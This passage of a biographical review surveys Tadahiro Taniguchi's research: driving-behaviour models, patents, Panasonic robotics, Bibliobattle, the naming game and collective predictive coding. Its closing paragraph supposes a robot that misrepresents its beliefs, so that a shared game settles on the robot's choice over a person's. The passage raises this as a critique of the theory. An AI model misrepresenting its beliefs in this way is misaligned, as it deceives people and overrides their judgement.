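Bando and colleagues judged the results intuitive on the whole but did not measure their accuracy. One error they described would matter a great deal in a car. When a nearby traffic light was green and a more distant one was red, the program could report only the red light. The random split also made the test easier, because the training and test scenes came from the same drive and some were probably adjacent.

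The prediction work had a different limitation. In the later paper *Modeling and Prediction of Driving Behaviors Using a Nonparametric Bayesian Method*, Hamada, Kubo and colleagues, including Bando and Hitomi, noted that the two-level approach had successfully predicted only symbols. A safety system that knows the next symbol is "brake" still doesn't know how hard the driver will press the pedal. They therefore modelled the continuous movements directly.

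### Patents

Kyoto University's staff database lists 13 granted Japanese patents with Taniguchi as an inventor, as of April 2025. More than half are about driving.

| Subject | Granted patents | Co-inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes, driving data and driver support | 7 | Takenaka on all seven, Bando on four |
| Control of robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | Yoshinobu Hagiwara and three others |
| Analysis and display of electrocardiograms | 2 | Yuichi Tamura and two others |
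| Electricity trading | 1 | None |
| Robots that learn movements | 1 | Naoto Iwahashi |

The driving patents were filed between 2012 and 2017 and closely follow the research. The earliest covers a device that recognizes driving scenes, and the next covers a device that estimates labels for them. A later patent covers choosing when to present information to a driver, which is similar to the subject of a 2015 conference paper on when an in-car agent should speak. The patents suggest that the inventors saw practical value in the work, but they don't show that it reached production cars.

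### The Panasonic cross-appointment

Taniguchi worked with Denso through a research collaboration between a university and a company. Panasonic also employed him, under a cross-appointment that began in April 2017. He stayed on the Ritsumeikan faculty and spent part of his working time in Panasonic's business innovation division.

Besides doing research, he was to advise on new technology in AI and robotics and help plan a strategy for new businesses, according to Univ Journal (2017). He would also run study groups to train people in these fields and help build a community around Ritsumeikan and the academic societies.

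Based on their own survey as of March 2017, Ritsumeikan and Panasonic described the appointment as the first in Japan in which a university faculty member worked for a private company under the cross-appointment system. Panasonic later shortened this to say that he was the first professor in Japan to join a private company, which is a much broader claim and surely wrong. *Biography* gives the defensible version, that it was Japan's first cross-appointment from a university to a company.

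His title at Panasonic, 客員総括主幹技師, has at least three English translations: "visiting chief engineer" (Panasonic), "guest general manager" (Univ Journal) and "visiting general chief scientist" (his own website). These all refer to the same position, not to promotions. His website lists him in the company's AI Solution Center, and by 2022 his affiliation on papers was the Digital & AI Technology Center of Panasonic Holdings.

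He has since become a senior technical advisor at Panasonic Holdings. Kyoto University's database listed him with that title in April 2025, the latest dated confirmation. Panasonic's undated staff page, *PEOPLE*, gives the same title and identifies him as a Kyoto professor. He therefore kept a role at the company after leaving Ritsumeikan in 2024 and very likely still has it.

### Plugging in a USB connector

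The clearest joint result is a robot that plugs in a USB connector. Okumura, Nishio and Taniguchi (2022) describe it in *Tactile-Sensitive NewtonianVAE for High-Accuracy Industrial Connector Insertion*. The task is easy for people but hard for robots because the plug can sit up to 3 millimetres off-centre in the gripper, and an error of more than about 1 millimetre makes the insertion fail. A camera can't measure the offset well because the gripper hides the plug.

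They solved the visibility problem with touch. One finger of the gripper carried a soft, transparent gel pad with a coated surface and a small camera behind it. When the plug pressed into the pad, the camera recorded the dent.

The robot also needed a world model, a learned model that predicts what a robot or agent will observe next, given what it does. The team started from NewtonianVAE, an existing model that compresses each camera image into a few numbers. They simplified its law of motion to

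xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + Δt × uₜ + noise

where x is the compressed image, u is the velocity that the robot commanded and Δt is the time between steps. The rule forces the numbers to behave like positions. If the robot moves 2 millimetres to the right, then the first number has to change by 2 millimetres too. The model thus learns to read the robot's position from an image, although nobody tells it the position in any image.

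The robot collected its own training data as follows:

1. It gripped a plug that was already in the socket, each time at a slightly different point.
2. It pulled the plug straight up. The plug was now exactly above the socket, so the camera image at that moment showed the correct target for that grip.
3. It recorded the dent in the gel pad.
4. It moved about at random for 10 seconds, recording images and velocities.

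Thirty repetitions gave 300 seconds of data, and training took 13 hours. The model learned to predict the target position x_g from the dent, so the robot could steer by a simple rule, u = x_g − x, which sets its speed in proportion to the remaining distance. At 20 corrections a second, each correction removes 5% of the remaining error, so a plug that starts 4 millimetres away should be within 0.3 millimetres after about two and a half seconds.

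The strongest rival combined an existing positioning method, coarse-to-fine imitation learning, with a neural network that estimated the plug's offset from the gel pad.

| Method | Successful insertions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 40 of 40 | 0.3 mm |
| Coarse-to-fine, offset from a neural network | 26 of 40 | 0.9 mm |
| Coarse-to-fine, no touch | 12 of 40 | 1.7 mm |
| Coarse-to-fine, offset from template matching | 11 of 40 | 1.8 mm |
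| Original NewtonianVAE, three versions | 0 of 10 each | Far above 50 mm |

The original model failed because its settings allowed far too much noise in the robot's movement. It used a standard deviation of 1 metre, whereas the new model used 0.1 millimetres, the arm's rated precision. Under the old setting, a 5-millimetre mismatch between a commanded movement and the compressed images adds only 0.005² / (2 × 1²), or about 0.00001, to the training penalty, so the model could violate the law of motion with almost no penalty. Under the new setting, the same mismatch adds 1,250. When the researchers put the old setting back into their own method, it also failed all ten attempts. It failed again when they removed what they knew about the size of the grip errors.

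The gain over the rival method is large and the explanation is convincing, but the task was narrow. The robot used one port of one USB hub fixed to a bench, and the controller corrected only the plug's horizontal position, not its angle. Forty successes in a row are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, which would be too high for most production lines. The researchers had also assembled the strongest rival method themselves from two published techniques.

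In the same year, Okada and Taniguchi (2022) published *DreamingV2*, a more general method for robots that learn by trial and error inside a world model. Many such models learn by reconstructing every camera image, including details that don't matter to the task. DreamingV2 instead learns to tell matching observations from non-matching ones. It also represents the world partly in discrete categories, which suit sudden changes such as a hand touching an object. It had the best scores on five simulated robot-arm tasks, but the connector study is better evidence of industrial use because it used a real robot.

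The collaboration has since moved on to other problems. In 2023 Okumura and Taniguchi co-authored a paper on using NewtonianVAE to pack several objects into boxes. Masashi Okada and Taniguchi published work in 2023 and 2024 on how stiffly a robot arm should respond when it touches things. They also worked with others on image recognition that estimates its own uncertainty, and on route planning for groups of robots whose travel times vary.

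Panasonic's web feature on Taniguchi credits him with bringing expertise in AI and robotics to the company and helping to shape its plans for new businesses. Panasonic was his employer as well as the publisher, so it had an interest in praising him. The papers are better evidence of what each side gained. The company got publishable methods aimed at the kind of manufacturing problems it faced, and Taniguchi got industrial colleagues and a demanding setting in which to test world models, which later became central to his theory of language.

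### Bibliobattle

Taniguchi's best-known work outside research has nothing to do with robots. He devised Bibliobattle in 2007 at Kyoto University, as a way for a study group to find books worth reading. The rules are short:

1. Each presenter brings a book that he or she has read and found interesting.
2. The presenters take turns, with five minutes each.
3. After each talk, everyone discusses the book for two or three minutes.
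4. At the end, everyone votes for the book they most want to read, and the book with the most votes becomes the "champion book".

By custom, presenters vote too, but not for their own book.

He calls this mechanism design for communication, meaning rules that lead people to share what they know without being told to. In economics, mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and works backwards to rules that produce it when people pursue their own ends. For example, the organizer of a study group wants to find good books but doesn't know what the members have read. If the organizer asks everyone for a recommendation, members may name books only out of duty. In Bibliobattle, a presenter who wants to win has to think about which book the audience would enjoy and explain why, which gives the organizer the missing information.

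The time limit stops a talkative member from taking over. Because people vote on the books, a nervous speaker with a fascinating book can beat a polished speaker with a dull one. The choice of book also reveals something about the speaker, which Taniguchi expresses in the slogan "know books through people, know people through books".

Bibliobattle's rules only have to work better than an ordinary book discussion, and experiments can test whether they do. Unlike an economist designing an auction, Taniguchi doesn't need a proof that his rules produce the best possible outcome.

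Taniguchi presented the game at an international workshop in 2009 as a scheme for informal communities, and a national contest for university students followed in 2010. In 2012 Bibliobattle won the grand prize of Library of the Year, a Japanese award for libraries and related projects. The next year, at a Tokyo Metropolitan Government training session for teachers, he lectured on how to run the game. He chaired the committee that promotes it from 2010 to 2015 and was later one of the committee's directors. Since 2016 he has headed the incorporated Bibliobattle Association.

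His books also show the game's spread from adult readers to schoolchildren, and then its place in his wider thinking about communication.

| Year | Book | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *ビブリオバトル* | General introduction to the game |
| 2013 | *ビブリオバトル入門* | Handbook, with the promotion committee |
| 2014 | *ビブリオバトルを楽しもう* | Children's guide, with two others |
| 2016 | *やるぜ! ビブリオバトル* | Speaking and listening through the game |
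| 2016 | *マンガでわかる ビブリオバトルに挑戦!* | Manga guide, with two others |
| 2019 | *賀茂川コミュニケーション塾* | Communication, from Bibliobattle to AI |
| 2021 | *コミュニケーション場のメカニズムデザイン* | Mechanism design for communication, with six others |

The game's popularity is easier to establish than its effects. In 2015 Taniguchi and his colleagues presented conference papers on Bibliobattle as an aid to communication between cultures. The title of one states that the chat after a session speeds up cultural exchange. That is plausible but slightly awkward for the theory, since the game's rules don't cover the chat. Claims that the game makes people read more would need particular care, because people who volunteer to present a book are probably keen readers already.

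### Trading time to speak

Taniguchi applied the same approach to meetings, where a few people often do most of the talking. From 2011 he and his colleagues studied a system in which participants trade speaking time. Each person starts with an equal allotment, uses it up by talking and can give some of it to someone else, such as an expert they want to hear more from. A chairperson can also ration time, but doesn't know who has something useful to say.

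In the title of a 2012 talk, Taniguchi asked whether the "invisible hand" could save meeting time. The group presented a web-conferencing version in 2014, and in 2015 compared speaking-time trading with Bibliobattle as two ways of setting how long people talk. Bibliobattle fixes every turn at five minutes and lets people compete over content, whereas trading lets them negotiate over time and leaves the content alone.

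The idea behind Bibliobattle resembles Taniguchi's research on electricity, which included the trading patent he held alone. That project, i-Rene, concerned a local grid on which participants would trade renewable power with one another instead of following a central plan. In both the grid and the Bibliobattle meeting, he relied on exchanges between individuals to produce an overall order that no one had specified. In a 2011 lecture, he connected Bibliobattle to his main subject by describing it as a process of making meaning between people and books.

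## Return to Kyoto: a theory of how societies form language

Since about 2023, Taniguchi has argued that language arises from exchanges between individuals, as order does in a Bibliobattle meeting, and has expressed this argument mathematically. His hypothesis, called collective predictive coding, is that a society forms language through shared, decentralized inference about the world.

The theory began when Sawaragi suggested the relationship between people and machines as a research topic. Taniguchi names Sawaragi as his supervisor in the closing chapter of *未来社会と「意味」の境界* (2023), a book he co-edited. The Ritsumeikan robots mostly learned words that people already used, so Taniguchi still needed a mechanism by which learners could create words together.

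### The Kyoto laboratory

The Taniguchi Laboratory at Kyoto works with real robots and simulated groups of agents. Its themes include the emergence of communication, language understanding that draws on several senses, and systems that include people. In December 2025 it had an assistant professor, Masatoshi Nagano, along with three project researchers, two doctoral students and six master's students.

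The laboratory describes many of its projects as extensions of work at Ritsumeikan's Emergent Systems Laboratory, and five Ritsumeikan graduate students were on its part-time technical staff. Nguyen Le Hoang, one of the project researchers, had already led two papers on the naming game with the Ritsumeikan group.

A grant for "co-creative learning" also moved. It was worth ¥41.86 million and ran from April 2021 to March 2026, according to its entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants, titled *Foundation of Co-creative Learning based on Symbol Emergence Systems Theory*. Taniguchi wanted a person and a robot to develop the words they needed for a shared task, such as cleaning a house, rather than have the robot learn from a human teacher whose language was treated as fixed.

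A second grant, from 2023 to 2028, concerns the structure of conscious experience. In *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) briefly mentions the hypothesis that the language a group creates may influence how its members' experiences are organized.

Taniguchi also leads a group in the Ishiguro project, which is part of the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme and is developing robots that people can operate remotely. A 2025 job notice from the Taniguchi Laboratory, *フィジカルAI、VLA、集合的予測符号化による「超ダイバーシティCA環境」の実現*, gives the target as one operator managing 100 robots of at least ten types, with 99% autonomy. A demonstration at 90% autonomy is due in 2028, and the project ends in November 2029.

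If 99% autonomy means that each robot needs help 1% of the time, on average one of the hundred robots needs the operator at any moment. If their problems are independent, two or more would need help at once about 26% of the time. The robots would therefore have to wait or settle some matters among themselves. The laboratory plans to use collective predictive coding to reconcile the intentions of people and robots.

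### The Metropolis-Hastings naming game

The theory starts from a game for two agents who cannot see into each other's minds. It takes its name from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. A round goes as follows:

1. Both agents observe the same object, and each assigns it to a private category.
2. The speaker proposes a name, drawn at random but weighted towards names that fit its own category.
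3. The listener accepts the name with probability min(1, P(listener's category | proposed name) / P(listener's category | current name)).
4. If the listener accepts, the proposed name becomes the current one. Otherwise the old name stays.

The agents then swap roles. As they play, they also adjust their categories to the names in use.

Suppose the current name is "toku" and the speaker proposes "mapi". The listener's category has a probability of 0.2 under "mapi" and 0.5 under "toku", so the listener accepts "mapi" with probability 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The listener would always accept a name that fitted better than "toku".

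The reason for this rule becomes clear once the speaker's evidence is included:

| | "mapi" | "toku" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of speaker's category, given the name | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of listener's category, given the name | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If the two names start out equally common, the speaker alone would favour "mapi" by two to one. An observer who could see both minds would multiply their probabilities and favour "toku" by 56% to 44%.

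The game produces the same result without the observer. When "toku" is current, the speaker proposes "mapi" two-thirds of the time and the listener accepts 40% of those proposals, so the name changes in about 27% of these rounds. When "mapi" is current, the speaker proposes "toku" one-third of the time and the listener always accepts, so the name changes in 33% of these rounds. In the long run, the pair uses "toku" 56% of the time.

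This works because the speaker's beliefs already determine how often it proposes each name, so they cancel out of the Metropolis-Hastings formula. The listener can calculate the remaining ratio alone. In his June 2024 slides, Taniguchi wrote that by creating language, people can integrate what they perceive as well as if they had connected their brains.

### What the proof covers

The mathematical result is sound but narrow. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, state it for two agents whose private categories and associations between categories and names stay fixed while they exchange names. The speaker must also propose names in proportion to its beliefs, and the listener must follow the acceptance rule. A junior employee who accepts every name the boss proposes breaks that rule. In the example above, if the boss always spoke, the pair would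 use "mapi" 67% of the time, and the employee's evidence would have no effect.

The game is harder to extend to larger groups. A 2023 paper led by Jun Inukai did so by applying the game recursively, but a simpler local version does not preserve the result. In *Atom as an Agent*, Hashimoto and Taniguchi (2026) analysed a version in which a speaker's four neighbours must all accept a proposal. If every agent has the same evidence L(w) for a shared value w, fully pooling the evidence of N agents gives a result proportional to the prior times L(w)ᴺ. The four-neighbour rule replaces L(w)ᴺ with L(w)⁵, because each decision involves only the speaker and four listeners.

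Full pooling and the four-neighbour rule can give very different results. Suppose that each of 1,024 agents finds one value just 1% more likely than another. Full pooling would favour that value by about 27,000 to 1, while the four-neighbour rule would favour it by 1.05 to 1. Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem either, because if 100 listeners each accept with probability 0.9, all of them will accept only about once in 38,000 proposals.

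The 2026 paper with Ishikawa also addresses the earlier game's assumption that attending to the same object gives two people something to name. Suppose two kinds of object are equally common, and two agents each recognize the kind correctly 90% of the time. When they look at unrelated objects, their categories match half the time. When they look at the same object, their categories match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so the shared object links their private states before they communicate.

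If the world really does divide into kinds, an object's kind explains this link, and a word can stand for that kind. But the word may not capture all of the link. Two people looking at an unusually large apple both see its size, which the word "apple" doesn't convey.

Taniguchi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 256 objects of four kinds. Two agents received different, noisy views of each object and formed their own clusters, with nothing to match one agent's labels to the other's. Across 16 runs, agents that played the naming game recovered the four kinds better on average than agents in the other communication conditions. The simulated world had clear categories by design, which favours the method. The model also leaves out how people come to know that they are attending to the same thing, and why they want to communicate.

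In 2023, Ryota Okumura, Taniguchi and two colleagues published an experiment on whether people playing the game accept the names their partners propose for objects as often as the Metropolis-Hastings formula predicts. The players' behaviour is hard to interpret because nobody can observe their private categories, so the prediction depends on a model of how each player sorts the objects. Many other rules would also lead people to accept well-fitting names more often, so the formula needs to be compared with those rules. Later experiments paired people with machines, and the project's researchers reported on KAKEN that the data supported their initial hypothesis.

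Researchers outside Kyoto have used the game. In *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026) simulated two agents that regulated their energy and body temperature and developed shared symbols for what to do, such as eat or sleep. The agents' preferences converged, but much of the agreement was built into the model. Both agents used a common table for interpreting the symbols, and an agent whose symbol was rejected could shift its preferences towards its partner's. The study is not yet an independent test of the game, both for this reason and because Takato Horii has also written with Taniguchi.

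### From a game to a theory of language

Predictive coding is the theory that an individual's brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. Taniguchi extends this theory to groups. Each person's categories help predict what that person sees and hears, and shared words connect everyone's categories. Under this hypothesis, when a society changes its words, it also revises its model of the world.

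In the mathematical version, a group learns by lowering a quantity called free energy, which has three parts:

F = R + I + C

R measures how poorly private categories explain what people observe. I measures how far those categories depart from what the shared word suggests, and C measures how far the choice of word departs from the words' prior probabilities. Changing a word can therefore be worthwhile even if it increases C, as long as it reduces R and I enough.

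No one has proved that this applies to real societies. In *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*, Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024) claim only that language could develop this way if people can take part in a game that performs the inference. In a June 2025 talk, *Collective Predictive Coding as a Model of Science*, Taniguchi (2025) asked whether people form norms as well as language in order to predict the world better. That seems plausible for words like "poisonous", but less obvious for polite forms or slang that marks group membership.

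Agreement on words is weak evidence for the theory, because simpler naming games also produce a shared vocabulary. A better test would check whether a real group's categories predict the world more accurately after conversation than its members' original ones did, and whether the improvement is about as large as the inference model predicts.

Grammar is another difficulty, because choosing between two names is much simpler than building sentences, and the two-agent proof concerns a single shared sign. Taniguchi's group has since studied how names might combine and adapted the game to image captions.

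The linguist Koji Kawahara approaches the subject from generative grammar, the tradition most focused on sentence structure. Kawahara (2025), in *言語学からみた記号接地，問題？*, argues that symbol grounding is not a problem for large language models, nor especially important to how children acquire language. Kawahara instead locates the problem in language as an equilibrium that symbol emergence produces. The paper criticizes the grounding problem rather than collective predictive coding, and it partly supports Taniguchi's change of question.

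### Language models, science and "System 3"

The theory also underlies Taniguchi's argument that language models inherit their knowledge of the world from people with bodies. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "world model": the private model that a person or robot learns by acting and observing, and an objective description of the world. It is hard to see how a program trained on text could acquire either.

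They suggest that it acquired something in between, a collective world model, by reconstructing from text some of the structure that people's private models shared. The result looks objective because it combines many points of view, but it contains only what people noticed and put into words.

Taniguchi also uses this argument to defend next-word prediction as a way of learning language. If language already represents what a community has observed, learning which words are likely to come next also means learning about those observations.

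The evidence they cite is mixed. Some researchers have found representations of space, time and even vision in models trained on text, while others have found such models unreliable at simulating the world. A more basic problem is that the positive findings can be explained without the naming game, because text written by people who have seen the world will contain information about it whether or not language arose through collective inference. To support his stronger claim, Taniguchi would need evidence that language combines people's observations in roughly the way his equations describe.

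His theory of science makes a similar comparison:

| In the model | In language | In science |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What a person sees or hears | Experimental data |
| Private representation | A concept | A hypothesis or insight |
| Shared representation | A word or sentence | A published paper or theory |
| Proposal and acceptance | Conversation | Submission and peer review |

A scientist writes a paper from a private hypothesis, and a reviewer judges it using different knowledge. Accepted papers therefore reflect both people's beliefs. Taniguchi and colleagues caution that a reviewer whose data differ greatly from the author's may reject papers unfairly often, which sharing the data would help prevent.

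The comparison is useful for thinking about why review needs people with different knowledge, but journals differ from the game in important ways. Authors choose what to submit with their careers in mind. The mathematics of the game also requires a listener to accept a worse proposal sometimes, which an editor would regard as a mistake.

The third extension is a classification of intelligence by speed. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thought (System 1) from slow, deliberate thought (System 2). *System 0/1/2/3* (Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues, 2025) adds a faster level and a slower one. System 0 is what the body does without computation, as when an unpowered walking machine descends a slope. System 3 is the very slow adaptation of a society through its language and other shared symbols. The framework draws on Henri Bergson's philosophy of time and grew out of Taniguchi's discussions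 with Yasushi Hirai, a Bergson scholar.

System 3 is the part that needs defending. A society accumulates knowledge that no single member holds, but that doesn't show that the society itself thinks. *System 0/1/2/3* works better as a way to organize research problems than as a theory that an experiment could refute.

His edited books have the same interdisciplinary aim. *記号創発システム論* ("Symbol emergence systems theory"), published by Shinyosha in 2024, is a collection of keywords by AI researchers and scholars in the humanities and social sciences, according to the blurb on the wiki page *Symbolic Emergent Systems*. In 2026 Springer published *Symbol Emergence Systems: An Interdisciplinary Discussion about Cognition, Language and Society*. In his Kyoto profile, *Creating intelligence, understanding ourselves*, Taniguchi describes the larger goal as a new field that examines the nature of human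 existence.

### Atoms as agents

The June 2025 talk was for a research programme on machine learning and physics. In October 2026, Taniguchi and Koji Hashimoto, a Kyoto physicist in that research community, published *Atom as an Agent*, which treats each atom as a player in the naming game.

Hashimoto and Taniguchi used a standard model of a magnet, a grid in which each atom's spin points up or down and neighbours tend to align. Physicists describe the whole grid by its magnetization, roughly the average of the spins, and the two researchers tested whether the atoms could find this quantity by communicating. Each atom proposed a value for a shared variable based on its own spin, and its four neighbours accepted or rejected it. The atoms then adjusted how they linked the variable to their spins.

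The program received snapshots of a 32-by-32 grid at 13 temperatures, without the physical law that produced them. Magnetization depends equally on every atom, so a successful program should give them all nearly the same weight. On a scale where 1 means identical weights, the selected run rose from 0.01 to 0.9997, and the other eight runs did about as well. The shared variable closely followed the magnetization.

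This is a neat demonstration of learning through local exchanges, but earlier machine-learning methods had also recovered magnetization from spin data. Hashimoto and Taniguchi acknowledge this, and they used a centralized calculation to choose among the trained models. We also can't infer much about human language from the result. Atoms don't perceive or mean anything, so a model that fits them equally well can't by itself explain what makes a word meaningful to a speaker.

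The paper's acknowledgements include thanks to members of the "Institute of Generative Science, Kyoto University (Preparatory Office)". The name indicates that the institute was still being set up in October 2026. Taniguchi and his colleagues call their model of research "generative science", so he is probably involved in the plan, but the acknowledgements list no post there for him or Hashimoto.

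### Living with AI

Taniguchi often addresses general readers on how people and robots might live together. His 2022 book *僕とアリスの夏物語* ("Alice and me: a summer story") looks beyond present-day AI, and in a 2023 public lecture he asked whether a future robot could grow up and become a friend. He began a 2023 magazine essay on language models with a baby who cries and a mother who interprets the cry and feeds the child. They have communicated before the child knows any words.

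His most direct statement on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is in the June 2024 slides. He argued that people can't avoid picking up language from AI. His example was "delve into", a phrase that GPT-4 used heavily. He checked Google search trends and found that searches for it had risen steadily since March 2023. Models learn from human writing, people absorb the models' habits, and later models learn from the result. The search data are only suggestive, since people may have looked up the phrase because it had become known as a sign of AI writing.

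He concluded that research on making AI obey should go together with what he calls symbiotic alignment, which considers how people and AI behave as a combined system. He listed this as a research topic, followed by a question mark. By the 2024 project report in KAKEN, he thought his experiments on people and machines learning together could contribute to it.

The slides don't discuss AI systems that deceive people or resist human control. The naming game offers little protection against these, because it has no way to give a person's judgement priority. Suppose a person's evidence favours one name by 0.6 to 0.4, while a robot's favours the other by 0.99 to 0.01. Played correctly, the game would settle on the robot's choice more than 98% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but the result would be the same if the robot were badly calibrated or were misrepresenting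 its beliefs.
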